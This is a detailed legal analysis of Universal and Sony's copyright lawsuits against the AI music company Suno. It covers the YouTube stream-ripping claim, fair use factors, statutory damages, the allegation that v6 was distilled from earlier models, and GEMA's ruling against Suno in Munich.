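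The comparison isn't exact, because Anthropic took books from pirate libraries, whereas the labels themselves put many of their recordings on YouTube. Suno can argue that it downloaded music from a lawful source, even if YouTube's terms didn't allow the downloads.

### The stream-ripping order of 18 August 2026

The labels asked to add the claim in September 2025. Suno objected that section 1201 doesn't forbid breaking a copy control, and that YouTube's cipher controls copying, not access, because anyone can play the music there for free.

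*Memorandum and Order on Plaintiffs' First Motion to Amend the Complaint* (Saylor, 2026) allowed the claim. At this stage, Saylor had to assume that the labels' factual allegations were true and decide only whether they made a plausible case. No higher court whose rulings bind him has interpreted this part of section 1201, so he looked at how courts elsewhere had applied it.

Saylor relied most on a case about VidAngel, a company that used outside software to decrypt and copy films on DVD. VidAngel argued that the encryption didn't control access because anyone with a licensed player could watch the discs. The appeals court rejected that argument, since permission to watch a film on a licensed player isn't permission to decrypt it some other way. Saylor added that the encryption would still be an access control if the studios gave away a player with every disc. By the same reasoning, free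 streaming on YouTube doesn't settle whether YouTube controls access.

Suno relied instead on a case about Lexmark printers. Lexmark used a digital check to block other companies' toner cartridges, and argued that the check controlled access to the printer's software. Lexmark lost because anyone who bought the printer could read the software directly from its memory. The court compared the check to a lock on the back door of a house with no lock on the front. Saylor saw no similar unprotected route to the recordings on YouTube because, according to the labels, its player is the only authorised way to reach them.

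The labels still have to prove how the technology works. In an older New York case, a company entered a website with a password issued to someone else. The court held that this wasn't circumvention, because the company had used the password system in the normal way, though without permission. If YT-DLP follows the same instructions as YouTube's player, Suno can compare it to that borrowed password, while the labels can compare it to VidAngel's software because YouTube meant the instructions for its own player. Saylor said the program might also fall in a grey area between the two.

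After the order, Suno added the defence that the labels have no standing to bring the circumvention claim. It says that "one or more" of them don't meet the constitutional requirements for suing, and that none meets the statute's requirement of being a "person injured" by the alleged circumvention. The lock belongs to YouTube, which isn't part of the case, but the labels own the recordings behind it and can argue that they lost control of permanent copies. If Suno won on standing, the infringement claims would remain.

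In April 2026 the judge in Sony's case against Udio also let a stream-ripping claim proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator's Dismissal Bid* (2026). Neither judge has decided that stream ripping from YouTube breaks the law.

### The refusal to add 61,026 recordings

On the same day, Saylor refused the labels' May 2026 request to add 61,026 recordings to the case. The labels had chosen these from the Audible Magic matches. Suno's lawyers called the request a "too-familiar page from the standard playbook" of large music companies, which they said sue over a few works and then expand the list when the evidence stage is nearly over. The labels blamed the delay on Suno's refusal to give them the data. Music Business Worldwide's *Why a fight over 61,000 recordings could shape the future* reports that Suno also cited the Udio case, where the judge had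 just refused to let Sony add 30,442 recordings.

According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge clears UMG and Sony to accuse Suno of pirating YouTube*, Saylor reasoned that so many new works would make the case slower and more complex, though he wrote that the size of the alleged infringement "is not a defense". He expected the fair use ruling to resolve the main issue and thought Suno was entitled to it without further delay.

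The refusal to add the extra recordings left the labels free to sue over them separately, and Saylor expected to be assigned that case too. According to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *UMG Recordings denied bid to add 61,026 additional works to 1st suit* (2026), Saylor considered a parallel case the lesser of two unappealing options. Universal and Sony sued again a month later, over more than 60,000 recordings and v6, so the refusal kept the first case small but did little to reduce what Suno might eventually owe.

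### How statutory damages work

A copyright owner who wins can ask for its actual losses and the infringer's profits, or choose statutory damages. Statutory damages suit this case because it is hard to estimate how much an owner lost from one song's inclusion in a training collection of tens of millions. The court sets an amount for each work, however many times Suno copied it. The totals below assume the same amount for every recording.

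| Type of infringement | Amount per work | 560 recordings | 61,026 recordings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Innocent, lowest possible | $200 | $112,000 | $12.2 million |
| Ordinary, minimum | $750 | $420,000 | $45.8 million |
| Ordinary, maximum | $30,000 | $16.8 million | $1.83 billion |
| Wilful, maximum | $150,000 | $84 million | $9.15 billion |

Suno could probably survive paying $84 million, which is a little over three months' income at the revenue it reported in February. The $9.15 billion figure is far more than the $5.4 billion at which investors valued the company in June. Anthropic's settlement with the authors came to roughly $3,000 a book. At that rate per recording, Suno would pay $1.7 million for 560 recordings and $183 million for 61,026.

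The highest awards require wilful infringement, meaning that Suno knew it was infringing or recklessly ignored the possibility. The labels quote Antonio Rodriguez, an early investor, who called lawsuits from music labels "the risk we had to underwrite". He also said that he probably wouldn't have invested if Suno had had label deals from the start. These remarks show that he expected a lawsuit, but not that he expected Suno to lose. A company that reasonably believes its copying is fair use has a good defence against a charge of wilfulness, and some judges have since accepted AI companies' fair use arguments about training.

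Suno pleads that any infringement was innocent, which requires that it had no reason to think it was infringing. That looks hard to show, because an investor in the company had planned for lawsuits. Suno also argues that some of the recordings are in the public domain and that the labels' registrations are invalid. Each recording it removed from the labels' list would reduce the maximum damages by $150,000.

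The stream-ripping claim carries separate damages of up to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, which adds at most $1.4 million for 560 recordings at one act per recording. The claim therefore matters much more as a way to avoid the fair use defence than for the damages it could add for these recordings.

### The rulings that bear on fair use

No American court had decided by early December whether training a music generator on recordings is fair use. The closest rulings concern text.

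| Case | What the company copied | Ruling | Main difference from Suno's case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic, June 2025 | Books, for a language model | Training was fair use, but the ruling didn't excuse pirated copies | The judge saw little resemblance between the outputs and the books |
| Kadrey v. Meta, June 2025 | Books, for a language model | Fair use, on the evidence presented | The authors had little evidence of market harm |
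| Thomson Reuters v. Ross, September 2026 | Summaries of legal points, for a search engine | Not fair use | The system found existing text and generated nothing |

A federal appeals court in Philadelphia decided the Ross case on 29 September, becoming the first appeals court in the country to rule on fair use in AI training, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026). Massachusetts is in a different circuit, so Saylor may follow the ruling but doesn't have to. The court stressed that it wasn't deciding a generative AI case, but lawyers expect its reasoning to be tested in such cases soon, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*.

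A California judge may rule sooner on song lyrics, in a case that music publishers brought against Anthropic. On 21 October she seemed open to the idea that "mash-up" lyrics from its model could be fair use (Law360, *Anthropic's Lyric 'Mash Up' May Be Fair Use, Judge Says*). Nine days later she called Anthropic's arguments "slippery" (Law360, *'I Can't Get An Answer'*). Her comments don't reliably predict how she will rule, let alone what Saylor will do.

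### The purpose of the copying

The first fair use factor depends largely on how broadly the court describes Suno's use of the recordings. Suno says it analysed them to build a tool for making new songs. The labels say it used music that entertains people to produce more music that entertains people. Both descriptions are accurate, but Suno's makes the use look transformative, or new in purpose, while the labels' makes it look like competition.

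Bartz supports Suno's description. Alsup called the training "spectacularly" transformative and gave weight to the fact that the outputs weren't copies of the books. The labels don't currently claim that Suno's outputs are copies either.

The ruling against Ross supports the labels. Ross had hired contractors to write about 25,000 training memos, and they based the questions on summaries from Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service. Ross argued that its customers never saw the summaries. According to *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (Brinsa, 2026), the court looked beyond the training to the product, which helped people find relevant law, just as Westlaw did. It found the use "minimally transformative, at best". Suno's description of training as "invisible to the public" resembles Ross's failed argument.

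The labels also rely on the Supreme Court's 2023 decision about Andy Warhol's portrait of Prince, which made a commercial use harder to justify when it serves the same purpose as the original. They point to Suno's promise of "radio-quality music" and to the paid plans that let users release their songs. They exaggerate when they say Suno's revenue is directly proportional to the number of songs it generates, since a subscriber pays the same for one song as for 500, but nobody seriously disputes that Suno is a commercial service.

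Suno's best reply is that its users make music as well as listen to it. Ross built a direct replacement for Westlaw, whereas a birthday song about someone's dog replaces very little in Universal's catalogue. A generated piano track on a streaming playlist is a closer substitute for that catalogue, and the same training lets Suno's models produce both kinds of music.

### The works and the amount copied

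The second factor favours the labels because recorded music is highly creative. In Ross, it slightly favoured the AI company because the legal summaries in that case were largely factual. Courts rarely treat this factor as decisive.

The third factor is how much of each recording Suno copied. In 2024 the labels said that it had copied at least the most important parts. After inspecting the data, they said in their proposed complaint that it had copied entire recordings. Copying a whole work can still be fair if the purpose requires it, and a model can't learn how songs develop from a few seconds of each.

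The harder question for Suno is whether it needed these particular recordings. Ross could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions, and the appeals court wrote that "ease is not a justification for copying". The labels can argue that Suno could have asked for licences, and can cite v6 as proof that it can train a model on licensed music. Suno can answer that much less free music was available than free court opinions, and that it built v6 with knowledge gained from the earlier models. That answer might help Suno show that it needed the recordings, but it would also support the labels' claim that v6 depends on the older copying.

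### Market harm and dilution

The labels say that Suno hurts both the licensing market and the market for recordings themselves. The two California judges refused to count lost training fees as harm because the argument is circular. A fee is lost only if the company had to pay it, which is what the court has to decide. The labels have better evidence of a licensing market than the authors in those cases had, because Warner, BMG and others now sell such licences. But Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026) takes Kadrey to mean that courts may not presume such a market exists, so the labels would need to prove both the market and the harm.

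The labels argue that a flood of generated songs will draw listeners and money away from human recordings, even if no generated song copies any particular one. The two California judges disagreed about this theory, known as market dilution. Alsup compared it to complaining that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Vince Chhabria took it seriously in Kadrey, but ruled for Meta because the plaintiffs had presented little evidence of dilution.

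The dilution argument may be stronger for music than for books, because a song takes seconds to generate and one track can easily replace another on a streaming playlist. The labels say that some Suno songs have more than 5 million streams. But Suno's lawyers will probably quote Universal's Michael Nash, who told investors in March that AI music's share of organic listening was tiny.

An economist could measure dilution by comparing kinds of music that AI has affected to different degrees. Suppose streams of Universal's background piano music fell by 6 percent over two years as AI-generated piano music became common, while streams of its opera recordings, which have few AI competitors, fell by 1 percent. The difference of 5 percentage points would be a rough estimate of the damage. The estimate would be too high if people were also losing interest in piano music for other reasons, and part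 of the damage would be due to Udio and other generators.

The labels also have to connect the harm to Suno's copying. A fully licensed generator could flood the market just as badly, so Suno could argue that only the extra competition from using unlicensed recordings counts as harm. The labels would reply that no such generator existed when Suno launched, and that Suno reached the market years earlier by not waiting for permission. Saylor will have to choose between these comparisons, and his choice could matter as much as the economists' figures.

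### Suno's allegation of anticompetitive conduct

Suno also accuses the labels of "anticompetitive activities that extend an unlawful monopoly" over making and selling music. It has used this wording since August 2024, and Udio, which shares its law firm, has pleaded the same. Suno makes the allegation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for things they suspect but can't yet confirm.

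The allegation is part of a defence called copyright misuse. A court can refuse to enforce copyrights if their owner uses them to gain power over something they don't cover, until the owner stops. Suno isn't asking for damages on this ground. It might argue that the majors used their catalogues to control who may build music generators. Warner's settlement and Universal's licences to Suno's competitors make it harder to allege a united refusal to license. A company can normally choose whom to license, so Suno would need further evidence, such as an agreement among the labels to deny it a licence.

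### The schedule

The case has moved slowly. In December 2025 the deadline for dispositive motions, which ask a judge to decide issues without a trial, was 14 August 2026, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Saylor grants amended scheduling order in Suno case* (2025). By July 2026 it had moved to 9 April 2027. On 30 October Saylor postponed it again, as PayAuthors reports, and set these dates:

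- 20 November 2026: end of fact discovery on the stream-ripping claim
- 28 January 2027: first expert reports
- 22 June 2027: dispositive motions.

The expert reports will probably contain the labels' main evidence of dilution. Each side will then need time to answer the other's motions, so a fair use ruling could easily come in the autumn of 2027 or later. If important facts are still in dispute, the case could go to trial, and the losing side will almost certainly appeal.

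## The September 2026 lawsuit over v6

On 18 September 2026, nine days after v6 came out, Universal and Sony sued Suno for the second time. Most of the new case repeats the 2024 lawsuit with more than a hundred times as many recordings. Universal and Sony also make a new argument, that v6 infringes even if Suno kept all of their recordings out of its training data.

### What the labels allege

The plaintiffs are Universal's UMG Recordings and Capitol Records, and Sony Music Entertainment with nine of its affiliates. According to PayAuthors, they list 60,202 recordings, 824 fewer than they had tried to add to the first case. They claim infringement of newer recordings, infringement of pre-1972 recordings, and circumvention of YouTube's protection against downloading. None of these three claims is about v6 alone, so the allegations about v6 presumably fall under the two infringement claims.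 Judge Saylor is assigned to both this case and the first.

The evidence about the earlier models is much better than the evidence about v6.

| | Earlier models | v6 |
|---|---|---|
| What Suno allegedly trained on | The labels' recordings | Outputs of the earlier models, and users' preferences about them |
| Where Suno allegedly got it | Often YouTube, by stream ripping | Its own service |
| Main public evidence | Suno's admissions and fingerprint matches | Statements by Suno's executives |
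| Suno's position | It took audio from YouTube, but the training was fair use | The accusation is wrong |

Schwarzkopp reports that the labels want damages, an order that Suno immediately stop using their recordings, and a jury trial. The damages would range from $45 million at the ordinary minimum of $750 per recording to $9.03 billion at the maximum of $150,000. The circumvention claim could add about $150 million, assuming one act per recording.

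The accusation against v6 doesn't increase the $9 billion maximum, because a court awards statutory damages once per recording, however many models Suno trained on it. It matters more for the order the labels want, which would stop Suno from offering its models. Suno has already retired the earlier ones, so the order would change little unless it covered v6, in which case it would threaten the whole business.

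It may also help the labels meet the deadline for suing. Copyright owners have three years to sue, and many courts count from when the owner discovered the copying or should have discovered it. Suno had a music generator on Discord in 2023, so some of its copying probably happened more than three years before this lawsuit. If training v6 was itself an infringement, that part of the claim is certainly in time.

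### Suno's reply

Suno said the accusations were flawed in both fact and law, according to Begeek. 葉 reported that Suno's spokesperson said v6 is meant to help more people make new music, not to imitate other people's work.

Suno filed its formal answer on 20 October. It again admitted training on millions of recordings and taking audio from YouTube, according to PayAuthors' *Suno's answer to the labels' second suit, over 60,202 more recordings* (2026). It denied that this was unlawful and said it didn't know whether the labels owned the 60,202 recordings. It also denied the remaining allegations, presumably including the one about how it trained v6.

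Suno's main defences are the same as in the first case: fair use, copyright misuse, and the labels' lack of standing to bring the circumvention claim. It also pleads that some of the copying was too slight to infringe, a defence that would fit a fragment of sound in an output better than the copying of whole recordings for training. Suno says it had a licence as well, although neither Universal nor Sony has announced one.

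### How distillation works

According to Schwarzkopp, the labels allege that Suno made v6 by "knowledge distillation". Developers often use this method to make a small, cheap model behave like a large one. The older model is called the teacher and the newer one the student. If v5.5 had been the teacher and v6 the student, the process would have looked like this:

1. Suno collects prompts, such as "slow soul ballad, female voice".
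2. v5.5 generates a song for each prompt.
3. v6 takes in the prompt and the song's codes up to some point, and predicts the next code.
4. The training program compares this prediction with v5.5's own, and adjusts v6's weights to bring them closer together.
5. After millions of songs, v6's predictions closely match v5.5's.

A common measure of the difference between the two models, for each prediction, is

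*D* = Σ *p*ₒₗₔ(*x*) × log( *p*ₒₗₔ(*x*) / *p*ₙₑᵥᵥ(*x*) )

where *p*ₒₗₔ and *p*ₙₑᵥᵥ are the probabilities that the old and new models give to each possible code *x*. *D* is zero only when the models agree exactly.

Suppose there are only three possible codes:

| Code | v5.5 | v6 before the correction | v6 after one correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 70% | 40% | 51% |
| B | 20% | 30% | 26% |
| C | 10% | 30% | 23% |

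One large correction moves v6's probability for code A more than a third of the way to v5.5's. Real corrections are much smaller, but there are many more of them.

Suno could also train v6 on v5.5's finished songs without using its probabilities. This is slower, because each song is one random draw from those probabilities, but with enough songs v6 would turn out much the same. Users generate about 7 million songs a day, so Suno has plenty.

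Through distillation, v6 could learn things that its licensed recordings don't contain. For example, a style of drumming might appear on Universal's records but nowhere in Warner's catalogue. If v5.5 learned the style from Universal's records and used it in its songs, v6 could learn it from those songs without processing a Universal recording.

### How learning from preferences differs

Preference data wouldn't teach v6 the drumming in the same way, because the usual method only makes v6's own songs more or less probable. If v6 never produces the drumming style, the style's probability is zero, and the method can't raise it because it only multiplies existing probabilities.

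In practice, few probabilities are exactly zero. Suppose v6 produces something like this style in one song in 10,000, and users like it so much that tuning multiplies its probability by 148 relative to everything else. The style would then appear in about 1.5 percent of songs. Tuning on preferences can therefore make a rare ability much more common, but only if the new model already has it to some degree.

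Direct preference optimisation would make the distinction less clear, because it trains the new model on the old songs themselves. If Suno used it, calling the data "preferences" would understate how much v6 derives from the earlier models.

### The argument that v6 inherits the infringement

The labels' argument has four steps:

1. Suno built the earlier models by infringing copying.
2. v6 learned from those models' outputs, or from users' preferences about them.
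3. The value of the labels' recordings therefore passed into v6.
4. So v6 infringes as well, and isn't a "fresh start".

The labels call v6 "the fruit of the same poisoned tree". They argue that training a new model on an infringing model's outputs only disguises the infringement.

The facts behind the first step are mostly settled. Suno admits taking audio from YouTube, and Begeek reports that a hack in July 2026 revealed it had also scraped songs and lyrics from services including Deezer and Genius. But the court still has to decide whether the copying was fair use. If it was, the argument about v6 fails, because there was no infringement for v6 to inherit. The circumvention claim could survive, but it concerns how Suno got the recordings rather than what v6 learned.

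The weaker form of the second step, that Suno used preference data, is easy to prove because Suno says it did. The stronger form, that Suno trained on old outputs, is uncertain because Suno has described its "user data" in different ways. The labels take the term to include the old outputs. Shulman's remark on the Billboard podcast gives them some support, though it would also fit a scoring model trained on those outputs. According to a New York Times report, summarised in Business Report's *From pirate to partner?*, Suno trained the model "primarily" on licensed Warner recordings, which is consistent with either reading.

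Suno's records could settle whether v6 learned from the earlier models. The list of files used to train v6 would show whether it included songs those models made, and the training programs would show whether v6 learned to match v5.5's predictions. The labels would need access to both, since fingerprinting alone would not detect distillation.

The third step is true in a commercial sense, because the recordings helped Suno build models that attracted millions of users, whose choices helped it tune v6. But copyright protects the sounds on a record, not every benefit someone gains from copying it. A guitarist who learns to play from pirated albums may be liable for the pirated copies, but the copyright owners have no claim on the records she makes afterwards unless she copies something protected.

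The value of the recordings matters more to how much money the labels could recover. They could ask for their losses and Suno's profits from the infringement instead of statutory damages, and argue that part of v6's profits came from the earlier copying. They would have to show a connection between the two, and Suno could try to attribute the profits to its licensed music, its engineers and its later preference data. If v6 makes little profit, statutory damages are likely to be worth much more.

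### Section 114(b) and newly generated sound

The last step is the hardest, because the labels are suing over recordings rather than compositions. Under section 114(b), a recording's owner controls only the actual sounds in it. When Suno trains a model on a v5.5 song, it copies that song's file, but if v5.5 synthesised everything in the file, none of the sounds come from a Universal or Sony record, however much the song resembles one. On this reading, training v6 on old outputs doesn't copy the labels' recordings, so Suno wouldn't need a fair use defence for it.

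AI music companies argue that their outputs "are per se lawful", according to Crowell & Moring's *Copyright law's nuances pose challenges to AI music suits*. Lane, a lawyer quoted in the article, suggests this may be why he hasn't seen anyone sue over a generated song for infringing the original song's recording. The labels' theory about v6 faces the same objection, since it depends on generated songs carrying something that belongs to the recordings' owners.

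The labels could try to get around this by finding outputs that "recapture" parts of a recording. The earlier model's output with CashMoneyAP's producer tag is the kind of example they would need, although a close imitation of the tag might still be lawful. Such outputs may be rare, but if one song in 100,000 contained a recaptured passage, Suno's users would generate 70 of them a day. Each would support a claim only about the recording it recaptured part of, not about all 60,202.

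The outputs resembling "Johnny B. Goode" would help less. v6 may have learned the melody from them, but that would matter to the song's publisher rather than to the owner of the recording.

The labels could also argue that v6 itself is a derivative work. But the right to make derivative works of a recording also covers only its actual sounds, and v6 consists of weights. The labels would probably have to show that v6 can reproduce sounds from their recordings, not merely that it learned from songs influenced by them.

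The closest ruling so far is unfavourable to the plaintiffs. In May 2026, Judge Alvin Hellerstein dismissed independent musicians' claim that Udio had infringed by preparing a derivative work, according to MLex's *US judge sustains DMCA circumvention claim against Udio by independent musicians* (2026). But he let the musicians amend the claim, and Saylor doesn't have to follow his ruling.

### Whether copyright law has a "poisoned tree" rule

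"Fruit of the poisonous tree" is a rule of criminal procedure. If the police search a house illegally and find a key to a storage unit, a court may exclude both the key and what they found in the unit. The rule is meant to remove the incentive for illegal searches. Even in criminal cases it has exceptions, such as when the police would have found the evidence anyway or when its connection to the search is too remote.

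Copyright law has no general rule of this kind. To decide whether a new work infringes, a court asks what protected material the new work takes from the old one. But judges sometimes consider copying that a company did while developing a product, even when the finished product contains no copied material.

In one such case, Sony's games business sued Connectix in 1999, whose software let people play PlayStation games on a computer. Connectix had repeatedly copied Sony's software while working out how the console operated, but its finished product contained none of Sony's code. A trial judge barred Connectix from selling the product. An appeals court lifted the ban in 2000 because it found that the copying was fair use.

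Universal and Sony can point out that a judge blocked Connectix's product because of how the company had developed it. Suno can answer that an appeals court lifted the ban, and that the case for banning v6 is weaker. Connectix copied Sony's software to make the product in dispute, whereas Suno copied the recordings to make earlier models. But Connectix won partly because it needed to copy the software to understand functions that copyright doesn't protect, and Suno will find it harder to make that argument about songs.

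American regulators have used something closer to a poisoned-tree remedy, in which a company must delete a model because of the data used to develop it. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission made Everalbum, a photo storage company, delete facial recognition models it had developed with customers' photos. That was a settlement under consumer protection law, so it doesn't give Universal and Sony a right to the same remedy.

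### What a court could do about v6

Even if v6 infringes, a judge wouldn't have to ban it. To get a ban, the labels would need to show that they face lasting harm that money can't repair, that a ban would be fair given the hardship to each side, and that it wouldn't harm the public interest. A ban would also hurt Warner, BMG and Believe, which earn money from v6 under their licences.

The licences could make it harder for Universal and Sony to get a ban. Music publishers suing Anthropic over lyrics failed to get an early injunction in 2025. According to AI Musicpreneur, Judge Eumi Lee thought other AI companies' licences suggested that money could make up for any harm. If Universal and Sony prove that training rights have a market price, Suno can argue that the court should award them that price instead of a ban. Universal's best answer may be that it refuses to license services that allow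 downloads, so no payment on Suno's current terms would be adequate.

A court could also issue a narrower order, requiring Suno to delete the preference data it collected before September and tune v6 again with newer preference data. Suno probably has enough of that by now. But if v6 had learned directly from the earlier models' outputs, deleting the old preference data wouldn't be enough, and Suno would probably have to retrain v6 from the start. Neither order would remove what Suno's engineers learned from building the earlier models.

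The law also allows a court to order the destruction of infringing copies and of equipment used to make them. That clearly could cover unlicensed recordings on Suno's servers. To have v6's weights destroyed too, the labels would have to show that the weights contain copies of their recordings or are a means of making such copies.

### Licences as evidence of a market

According to Schwarzkopp, the labels cite Suno's agreements with Warner, BMG and Believe as proof that a market for AI music licences exists. This supports their argument on market harm, because it suggests that Suno's unlicensed copying cost them a licence fee. Music Business Worldwide's *Sony Music sues Udio again, asserting over 30,000 recordings* reports a similar argument in Sony's second case against Udio, where Sony says Udio's "belated embrace of licensing" underscores that the earlier copying was unlawful.

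Counting lost licence fees against fair use is circular, a problem that troubled the two California judges in the cases about books. If a publisher could defeat fair use by offering to sell licences for two-line quotations, no critic could rely on fair use to quote two lines of a song in a review, because every critic who didn't pay would have cost the publisher a fee.

Courts have limited the problem without fully solving it. In 1994 an appeals court in New York ruled against the oil company Texaco, whose scientists had photocopied journal articles. The court counted lost licence fees, but only from "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed" markets. These fees qualified because publishers already had an organisation that sold permission to photocopy. Universal and Sony can likewise point to an existing market for AI training licences in 2026. It is harder for them to show that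 one existed in 2022 or 2023, when Suno was copying music for its first models, though they could argue that it was already likely to develop.

Buying a licence later doesn't prove that the earlier copying was illegal, either. In 1994, the Supreme Court noted that 2 Live Crew might have asked for permission to parody "Oh, Pretty Woman" simply to avoid a lawsuit. Suno could likewise have signed licences to end disputes, gain the industry's help or offer remixes that clearly need permission.

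In the first case, Universal and Sony asked to see the terms of Suno's agreement with Warner, and Magistrate Judge Paul Levenson refused on 6 April 2026. He wrote that settlements have "little persuasive bearing" on identifying markets for intellectual property, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Suno fights to keep Warner Music settlement terms away from UMG*. He also thought that disclosure could discourage other companies from settling.

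The price of a settlement includes the value of avoiding a trial. A company with a 1 percent chance of having to pay $9 billion might reasonably pay up to $90 million to remove that risk, even if it was 99 percent sure it had done nothing wrong. An outsider couldn't tell how much of a $90 million agreement was for the music.

The labels replied that Warner could have only settled its old claims but had also granted a "go-forward license" for training new models. They argued that the fee would help show what Suno had saved by not paying earlier. Suno answered that federal rules on settlement evidence bar the labels from using the agreement to prove damages, and that seeing it would give them insight into Suno's negotiating position. Yet Suno's *Defendant's Unopposed Motion for Leave to File a Response to Plaintiffs' Objection* (2026) describes the Warner deal as a "commercial agreement", which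 fits the labels' description.

The labels asked Saylor to overrule Levenson. On 21 September, Schwarzkopp wrote that nobody outside the deal knew its terms. Levenson's ruling decided only whether the labels could see the agreement, so it doesn't stop them from arguing that a market exists.

BMG's agreement also settled Suno's past use, so its price may include some of the same litigation risk. Believe announced no such settlement, so its licence would give a court better evidence of what Suno would pay for music alone. But that licence covers musicians who choose to take part, many of them without a label, and its price may be a poor guide to the price of Universal's hits. Klay's licences from all three major labels could be more useful, because they apparently didn't settle a lawsuit.

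### Suno's request to pause the case

On 30 October, Suno asked Saylor to pause the case until he had ruled on fair use in the first. PayAuthors reports that Suno said the two cases had the same claims, facts and defences. Suno argued that the first case might settle whether training was fair use, whether the labels' theory of market dilution is valid, and whether the law on digital locks covers YouTube's rolling cipher. Saylor had suggested in August that he could pause a parallel case for this reason. Anthropic made a similar request in March after music publishers sued it a second time, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Asks Court to Pause Music Publishers' Second Lawsuit* (2026).

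No ruling on Suno's request had appeared by early December. Suno has a good argument for pausing the claims about the earlier models, since checking who owns 60,202 recordings would take a lot of work that a fair use ruling could make unnecessary. The argument is weaker for v6, because the first case is about models that Suno has retired. If Suno loses on fair use in that case, Saylor will still have to decide whether v6 inherited anything from earlier models.

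A pause would also reduce the practical importance of a ruling against v6. The deadline for asking Saylor to decide the first case without a trial is 22 June 2027, more than nine months after v6 came out, and his decision will come later. Suno used to release a new model every few months, so it could have replaced v6 by then. It would also have much more preference data from users of the licensed models, so it could give up the earlier data more easily.

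The labels may therefore want to examine v6's training now, even if the rest of the case waits. Suno says it is preserving relevant data. To test the distillation claim, the labels would need Suno's training records for v6 and a copy of the model as it stood on launch day, before Suno added more music.

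## Claims by songwriters, publishers and performers

Warner, BMG and Believe can license only the rights they control. "Forever Young", a 1984 hit by the German band Alphaville, came out on a Warner label, so Warner could have supplied the recording for v6. But the German collecting society GEMA has won a lawsuit against Suno over the composition. Other songwriters, publishers and performers are also suing, and even a settlement with Universal and Sony wouldn't end their cases.

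| Claimant | Filed | Right asserted | Models concerned | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEMA, Germany | 21 January 2025 | Compositions | v3.5 and v4 | GEMA won on 31 July 2026, subject to appeal |
| Koda, Denmark | 4 November 2025 | Compositions | Earlier models | Pending in September 2026 |
| Round Hill, US | 17 August 2026 | Compositions | Earlier models | Complaint filed |
| Jason Isbell and others, US | 31 August 2026 | Names, identities and voice data | v4.5, v5 and v5.5 | Complaint filed |
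| SOCAN, Canada | 2 September 2026 | Public performance of compositions | Earlier models | Claim filed |
| Elvis Presley's rights holders, US | 6 November 2026 | Voice, likeness and copyright | Not reported | Complaint filed |
| Eight Mile Style (Eminem's publisher), US | Early November 2026 | Compositions | Not reported | Complaint amended in November |

The first five claimants sued before v6 came out. No ruling is known in any case but GEMA's.

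### The songs in the GEMA case

GEMA represents more than 100,000 composers, lyricists and publishers. Its *Court rules in favour of music creators* says that Suno ignored repeated requests to license the disputed songs. These were Kristina Bach's "Atemlos durch die Nacht", Boney M.'s "Daddy Cool" and "Rasputin", Alphaville's "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young", and the chorus of Lou Bega's "Mambo No. 5". *KI-Flash* (2026), from the law firm SKW Schwarz, says the dispute was about melody, harmony, rhythm and arrangement, not lyrics.

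GEMA's staff and lawyers typed each song's lyrics, its title and a style such as "80s, Synth pop, male voices" into v3.5 and v4, without giving any notes or chords. According to the judgment by Munich Regional Court I (2026), they entered the prompt 176 times for "Atemlos", 124 for "Big in Japan", 14 for "Daddy Cool", 12 for "Forever Young", 8 for "Rasputin" and 4 for "Mambo No. 5". For each song, they gave the court the output that showed the resemblance most clearly.

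Suno argued that these prompts had pushed the models towards the originals. Lyrics fix the number of syllables and much of the stress, but they leave the tune open. If a model had only two plausible choices for each note of a 20-note melody, it would produce the right melody by chance about once in a million attempts, so the chance of a match in 176 attempts would be roughly 1 in 6,000. With five choices per note, it would be about 1 in 540 billion. The court didn't require an exact match, which improves the odds, but luck is still a poor explanation for six recognisable songs. The judges ruled out chance because the matches were so long and complex.

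### What the court held under German law

The court concluded that the models had memorised the songs, meaning that their weights held enough of each one to reproduce it. Suno kept copies of the models on servers in Germany to deliver songs quickly to German users. The court treated each stored model as an unlawful copy of the six compositions, even though it contained no audio files. On that reasoning, Suno couldn't end the infringement by filtering prompts or outputs alone, because the copy would remain in the model.

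German law lets people copy works to analyse them for patterns, under an exception for text and data mining. Morrison Foerster explain that the court accepted that this exception can cover the preparation of training material, but not songs that remain in the finished model. Suno also failed to meet the exception's requirement of lawful access, because it had bypassed YouTube's rolling cipher. The court didn't ban all unlicensed training, so a developer with lawful access to music might still rely on the exception if its model kept no recognisable songs and the rights holders hadn't opted out.

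The court held Suno, rather than its users, responsible for the outputs, because Suno had chosen the training data and its models had supplied the tunes. It also held that merely offering the service in Germany communicated the songs to the public. The court rejected one of GEMA's arguments, that Suno had made the songs available on demand, because the judges doubted that people could get a song whenever they wanted if it might take 176 attempts.

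### Why a German court ruled on fair use

The Munich court rejected Suno's fair use defence for the training in the United States. The court applied German law, which has no fair use defence, to the models and outputs in Germany. Press summaries often omit this distinction.

The court could consider Suno's training in the US because a German rule lets a collecting society bring its claims against one infringer in a single court. According to Reed Smith's *GEMA notches a second transatlantic AI copyright win in Germany* (2026), songwriters, publishers and labels can't use this rule themselves. The judges then researched US law without appointing an American expert, and found that all four fair use factors counted against Suno.

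Their main reason was that simple prompts had produced songs very close to the originals, while the authors in the Anthropic and Meta book cases hadn't shown such outputs. SKW Schwarz also report that the court treated bypassing the rolling cipher as a breach of section 1201 and as evidence of bad faith, which goes further than Judge Saylor has so far.

American judges don't have to follow the Munich ruling, and its main reason doesn't apply to Universal's and Sony's cases, because they don't currently claim that Suno's outputs copy their recordings. The ruling is more useful to an American publisher who can show that an output repeats a melody. GEMA's statement that US law requires AI companies to get licences from it is broader than the court's reasoning, which depended on how closely the outputs resembled particular songs.

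### The orders and the possible appeal

The court ordered Suno to stop copying the six works for training in the United States, storing them in models in Germany, offering them through its service there and distributing the infringing versions. Suno could be fined up to €250,000 for each breach. It must also tell GEMA how extensively it used the works and what it earned from them, and pay damages that the court hasn't yet set.

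The orders on disclosure and damages cover only four of the six songs. They appear to exclude "Big in Japan" and "Forever Young". GEMA had no agreement on AI rights with one of those songs' three composers, and the other two composers had authorised it only to seek an order stopping the infringement.

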